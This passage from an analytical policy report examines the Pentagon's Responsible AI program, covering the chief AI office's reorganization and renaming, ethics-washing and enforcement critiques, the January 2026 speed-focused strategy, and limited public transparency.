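Shanahan and Horowitz feared that DoD would adopt AI too slowly. Neither was making a point about ethics or safety, so their criticism is weak evidence that Responsible AI suffered. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is a better precedent. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials reportedly said that making the unit answer to the research under secretary had "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered that the unit's director report directly to the Secretary.

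The same thing could happen to Responsible AI. Disputes the council doesn't settle are now a level further from the Deputy Secretary, because the CDAO reports to an under secretary. That official is a peer of the under secretaries for acquisition, personnel and intelligence and can't overrule them. On the other hand, the research office shares responsibility for writing the Pathway's standard contract language, and that might be easier with it and the CDAO under one boss.

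The evidence of what actually happened is thin:

- Staff: The hold-up in filling the Responsible AI vacancies is the most direct sign of harm. However, DefenseScoop reported that senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving in large numbers for months before the move, and GAO gave no earlier count of filled posts for comparison.
- Policy: The move forced DoD to reopen a founding directive that it had only just finished. The Capstone Directive was already late by then, so the move can be blamed for at most part of that delay. The January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of Responsible AI, but the Secretary issued it and could have done so wherever the CDAO sat.
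- The council: It stopped meeting months before the move, so the move can't explain the lapse.

### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change follows a September 29 executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). DoD said existing programs and partnerships would continue. Its announcement described the office's job as getting tools to warfighters "at speed and scale" and did not mention Responsible AI.

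A new name alone should make little difference to the program, but the uncertainty about who works there is more worrying. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who suggested that several senior roles were unfilled. DoD spokespeople did not provide an updated account of how the office is organized, and the office has removed most of its leaders' names from its website. None of this shows that the Responsible AI Division has lost staff since February, but outsiders have no good way to check.

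The renaming came 30 days after GAO's audit of the council. The renamed office is now responsible for the audit's two recommendations, and DoD is still rewriting the office's founding directive.

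## Outside criticism: ethics-washing, weak enforcement and little public information

GAO and the Inspector General mostly checked whether DoD was doing what it had promised. Outside critics have questioned whether the promises meant much, whether anyone enforces them, and whether the public can check that DoD keeps them. Most of this criticism targets the ethical principles or the department's leaders rather than the council itself, which is relevant mainly because its job was to help put the principles into practice.

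### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing is the use of ethical statements to improve an organization's image without changing what it does. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, raised this concern in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* on the day DoD announced its AI principles in February 2020, 15 months before the council existed. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," she said. DoD had called for "appropriate" levels of judgment and care, a word Suchman criticized as "open to a lot of interpretations".

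DoD needed to repair its reputation with the technology industry. In 2018, employee protests had led Google to drop out of Project Maven, and General Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, said the principles were helping to win the industry back. This need gave DoD a motive for ethics-washing, but also a reason to make real changes, since engineers working on military projects would be well placed to notice if nothing changed.

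Shanahan replied that the wording was deliberately broad because specific restrictions could go out of date and constrain soldiers. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. This is a good defense of broad principles, since "appropriate judgment" applies even to today's language models, which nobody writing detailed rules in 2020 would have had in mind. But broad principles need detailed rules to supplement them, which DoD can revise as the technology changes. Whether the charge holds therefore depends on what DoD wrote after the principles.

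The Pathway is the best evidence against the charge of ethics-washing. It lists 64 tasks and names the offices responsible, so outsiders can count how many DoD finishes. An organization interested only in its image would be unwise to publish such a list. Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’* that the tasks "begin to provide some specificity". Three months earlier, CNAS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022) had called for practices that were "digestible, actionable, and repeatable" across DoD. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told Defense News that the Pathway was a good start, but that methods for testing machine learning were still unclear at times, so scientists did not always know how these systems fail.

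Most of the warmer praise in the DefenseScoop article came from former DoD officials and people at consulting firms, so the reservations are more useful. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, warned that shared repositories and workspaces would not work if data stayed in silos and access to applications was restricted. Three years later, the Marine Corps told GAO that it couldn't get Responsible AI tools on classified systems. Kim Crider, a retired general working at Deloitte, urged people across the department to keep talking to each other because a problem on one project might be common to many. The council could have been a place for those conversations, but it stopped meeting about two years after the article.

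CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, made a more precise complaint about vagueness. In *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, it argued that the principles were not sufficient because engineers, testers, program managers and operators needed standard definitions suited to their own work. It proposed taking these from a draft framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, DoD would replace "governable" with the institute's definition of "safe" and add terms such as robustness and explainability. However, CSET would have let DoD keep its own definition of "responsible", so Suchman's problem with "appropriate" would have remained.

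Some contractors also wanted clearer terms. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Urged to Do More Against Biased Artificial Intelligence*, Ron Keesing of the contractor Leidos said that without formal definitions of words like "fairness", people can believe they are doing the same thing when they are not. Pramod Raheja, who runs a robotics company, said that a company bidding for a contract follows the stated requirements and won't necessarily go beyond them. DoD partly met the demand for definitions with its 2023 lexicon of AI terms, but four of the ten projects in GAO's survey still had no requirements aligned with the tenets.

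Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, proposed a different test of the principles, which was whether they would be adopted outside the United States. The Washington Times (2020) quoted her as explaining that international law is unclear in several areas of military AI. The evidence on adoption abroad is partial. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) reports that the AI Partnership for Defense, an international forum, focused its tenth meeting on carrying out Responsible AI. Ten meetings show lasting interest among partners, but not that any of them adopted the principles.

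Ethics-washing was a reasonable worry in 2020, but the term is too strong for the next four years, when DoD wrote a plan, built tools and finished some of the work, though far too slowly. It fits even less well after January 2026, when DoD's leaders largely stopped presenting military AI in ethical terms.

### Weak enforcement

Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, described the tenets' legal weight in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026): "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day ..." A DoD instruction is formal policy that assigns duties and procedures. A memo from the Deputy Secretary is still a direction from DoD's second most senior official, and Czyz said that people building AI understood the tenets to be important. But new leaders can easily override or ignore an old memo. The CDAO can now issue instructions, so DoD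 could give the tenets firmer status without waiting for Congress.

Formal status would help, but it would not guarantee enforcement. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), notes that DoD disclosed in 2019 that it had never required any weapon to go through this review.

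Toh and Ayoub also criticize the ethical principles, which are not legally binding in themselves, although DoD can write them into directives or contracts. Their best evidence comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which in 2021 turned the principles into guidelines and gave vendors worksheets with questions such as how they prevented others from manipulating a model. A year later, the unit's own review found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that DoD lacked the people and tools to assess the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not tell whether anyone still followed them.

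The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, is a separate and broader tool. It takes a project team through six steps:

1. Identify the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, and write down what could go wrong.
2. Turn those concerns into things the team can measure.
3. Use technical tools and design changes to reduce the problems.
4. Check whether the system now meets the standards the team set.
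5. Document the decisions and results so that others can trace them later.
6. Monitor the system in use for signs that its performance is getting worse.

A team building software to recognize vehicles might note that the software could confuse civilian and military trucks at dusk. It might then set a maximum error rate for dusk images, retrain the model, test it against that limit, file the results and keep checking after deployment. This is sensible engineering, and the team would have identified at least one operational risk, unlike the four GAO respondents that had identified none.

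The toolkit's weakness is that it is voluntary. Teams short of time can skip it, and those that use it largely decide for themselves which concerns to consider and whether their answers are adequate. Teams using commercial models may also lack the information they need, as the Defense Innovation Unit found. NPR reported that officials told GAO more access to people who know the guidelines would help. However, the division that could provide those people is short of staff.

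The current administration has not abandoned this work. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a biography of DoD's Responsible AI chief, describes the toolkit as a focal point of one part of the government's AI Action Plan. It also credits Johnson's division with issuing DoD's generative AI policy and leading its red teaming of frontier models, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The biography is not a neutral source, but these are substantial jobs for such a small team.

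The team may also have shrunk. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Responsible AI office began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. They give no numbers, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Still, their account fits GAO's finding that the CDAO was unlikely to hire.

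### What the January 2026 strategy changed

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The section on Responsible AI has the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth gave three orders:

- The CDAO was to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, because Hegseth did not want models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interfered with truthful answers.
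- The under secretary for acquisition was to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, which was July 8. Vendors' terms of service could then no longer rule out lawful military uses.
- The CDAO was to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

Hegseth gave a fuller definition three days later in a speech that the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. This definition keeps accuracy, security and legality from the earlier approach but leaves out traceability and the ability to switch a system off. The law does not fill that gap. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, but they don't specify how a program office should test an image classifier or what records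 it should keep.

Hegseth also said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI," but the strategy does not cancel the five principles, which include "equitable." He associated the word with social ideology, whereas the principle concerns unintended bias, which in military systems is often error. Suchman told Bloomberg Government that image recognition becomes "very, very noisy" when lighting, background or orientation changes, and that unbalanced training data makes errors more likely. A system that misidentifies vehicles unlike those it was trained on fails Hegseth's own test of factual accuracy, so DoD will need much of the same testing even if it renames the principle.

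Hegseth argued mainly for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that DoD should tolerate some mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it. The memo created a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The tenets and the Pathway are not statutes, so the board could presumably waive them. Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast the seven leading AI projects were deploying, while the CDAO had no comparable metrics for Responsible AI.

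The case for speed has merit. Slow procurement harms soldiers, and delaying a newer model can make them less safe, since it may be more reliable than the one it replaces. Hegseth's complaint about councils that "coordinated but never decided" also fairly describes the Responsible AI Working Council, which had no decision-making power. The Council was not among the three innovation councils he abolished that day.

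Critics of the strategy were writing about the department, not the council. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the ethical principles "conspicuously absent" and warned that commanders might interpret the remaining policy on human control differently, or ignore it. In 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that halving DoD's operational testing office signaled faster adoption "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s".

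Kane and Chaudhry favor rapid adoption and think many of the barriers Hegseth removed should have gone long ago, which makes their criticism harder for his supporters to dismiss. They object that DoD has not built enough capacity to test what it buys. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, DoD had missed the deadlines for all three by August.

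Kane and Chaudhry also discuss who should set limits on military AI. The AI company Anthropic had tried to bar DoD from using its model Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and DoD responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. DoD has a strong argument that an elected government should make such decisions. Kane and Chaudhry agree that leaving them to companies is a problem, but argue that DoD's claim to be the sole judge is weaker while it can't properly test the systems. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum, the White House promised that systems would be "robust, steerable, controllable". Kane and Chaudhry reply that the memorandum didn't name an office to ensure this or direct any money to it.

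Before 2026, DoD officials argued that responsibility was compatible with speed because people adopt technology faster when they trust it. In 2022, Jane Pinelis, then DoD's chief of AI assurance, called the Responsible AI guidelines an advantage over adversaries and said "we don't need to be the fastest", just "fast enough". Meserole said that some commanders were indeed reluctant to use technology they did not trust.

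The events of 2026 complicate that argument. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but commanders relied on it heavily without public evidence that it had.

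A better argument for testing is that it prevents misplaced trust. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the operators had no way to question the sensor data. Distrust might have saved those lives, though it would have slowed the Patriot's use.

### What the public can find out

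The Pathway appears to be the only document the council has published. The council does not appear to have made public a list of its current members, minutes of its meetings, or progress reports. Hicks's 2021 memo names the organizations with seats on the council but not the people who fill them. GAO was apparently the first to report publicly that the council had stopped meeting, and it did so 14 months after the meetings had resumed.

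The CDAO has been much more willing to publicize its own work. It held a three-day forum on Responsible AI in October 2024, shortly before or around the time the council stopped meeting. That month Hicks defended DoD's record in remarks posted by Joint Base San Antonio, saying "our AI is more resilient and effective than ever", but outsiders had little way to check whether this was true.

DoD has since released less information. Vincent reports that the office removed basic details of its priorities and structure from its website after it was renamed in November 2026. The leadership page now lists only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. DoD spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. Savan Kong, a former DoD official, said that openness during a transition builds trust and that removing the information "does the opposite". This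 criticism applies to the office and the department rather than the council, which already had little public presence.

DoD also keeps its AI inventories secret, according to Toh and Ayoub. Outsiders therefore can't take a list of projects and ask which ones have a risk assessment or independent testing.

DoD has good reason to withhold detailed test results and some names. In a separate audit of DoD's digital footprint, GAO warned that malicious actors can use publicly accessible data to endanger missions and personnel. An enemy who knew exactly when a target recognition system fails could exploit the weakness, and naming the staff of a sensitive program could expose them to hackers.

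Security is a poor reason to withhold the council's meeting dates, a future charter or the number of unfinished tasks. GAO has already published the period of the lapse, the vacancies and the task count, and none of them would help an enemy much. DoD could also say when it will fix the problems GAO found. NPR asked in October 2026 and received no response.
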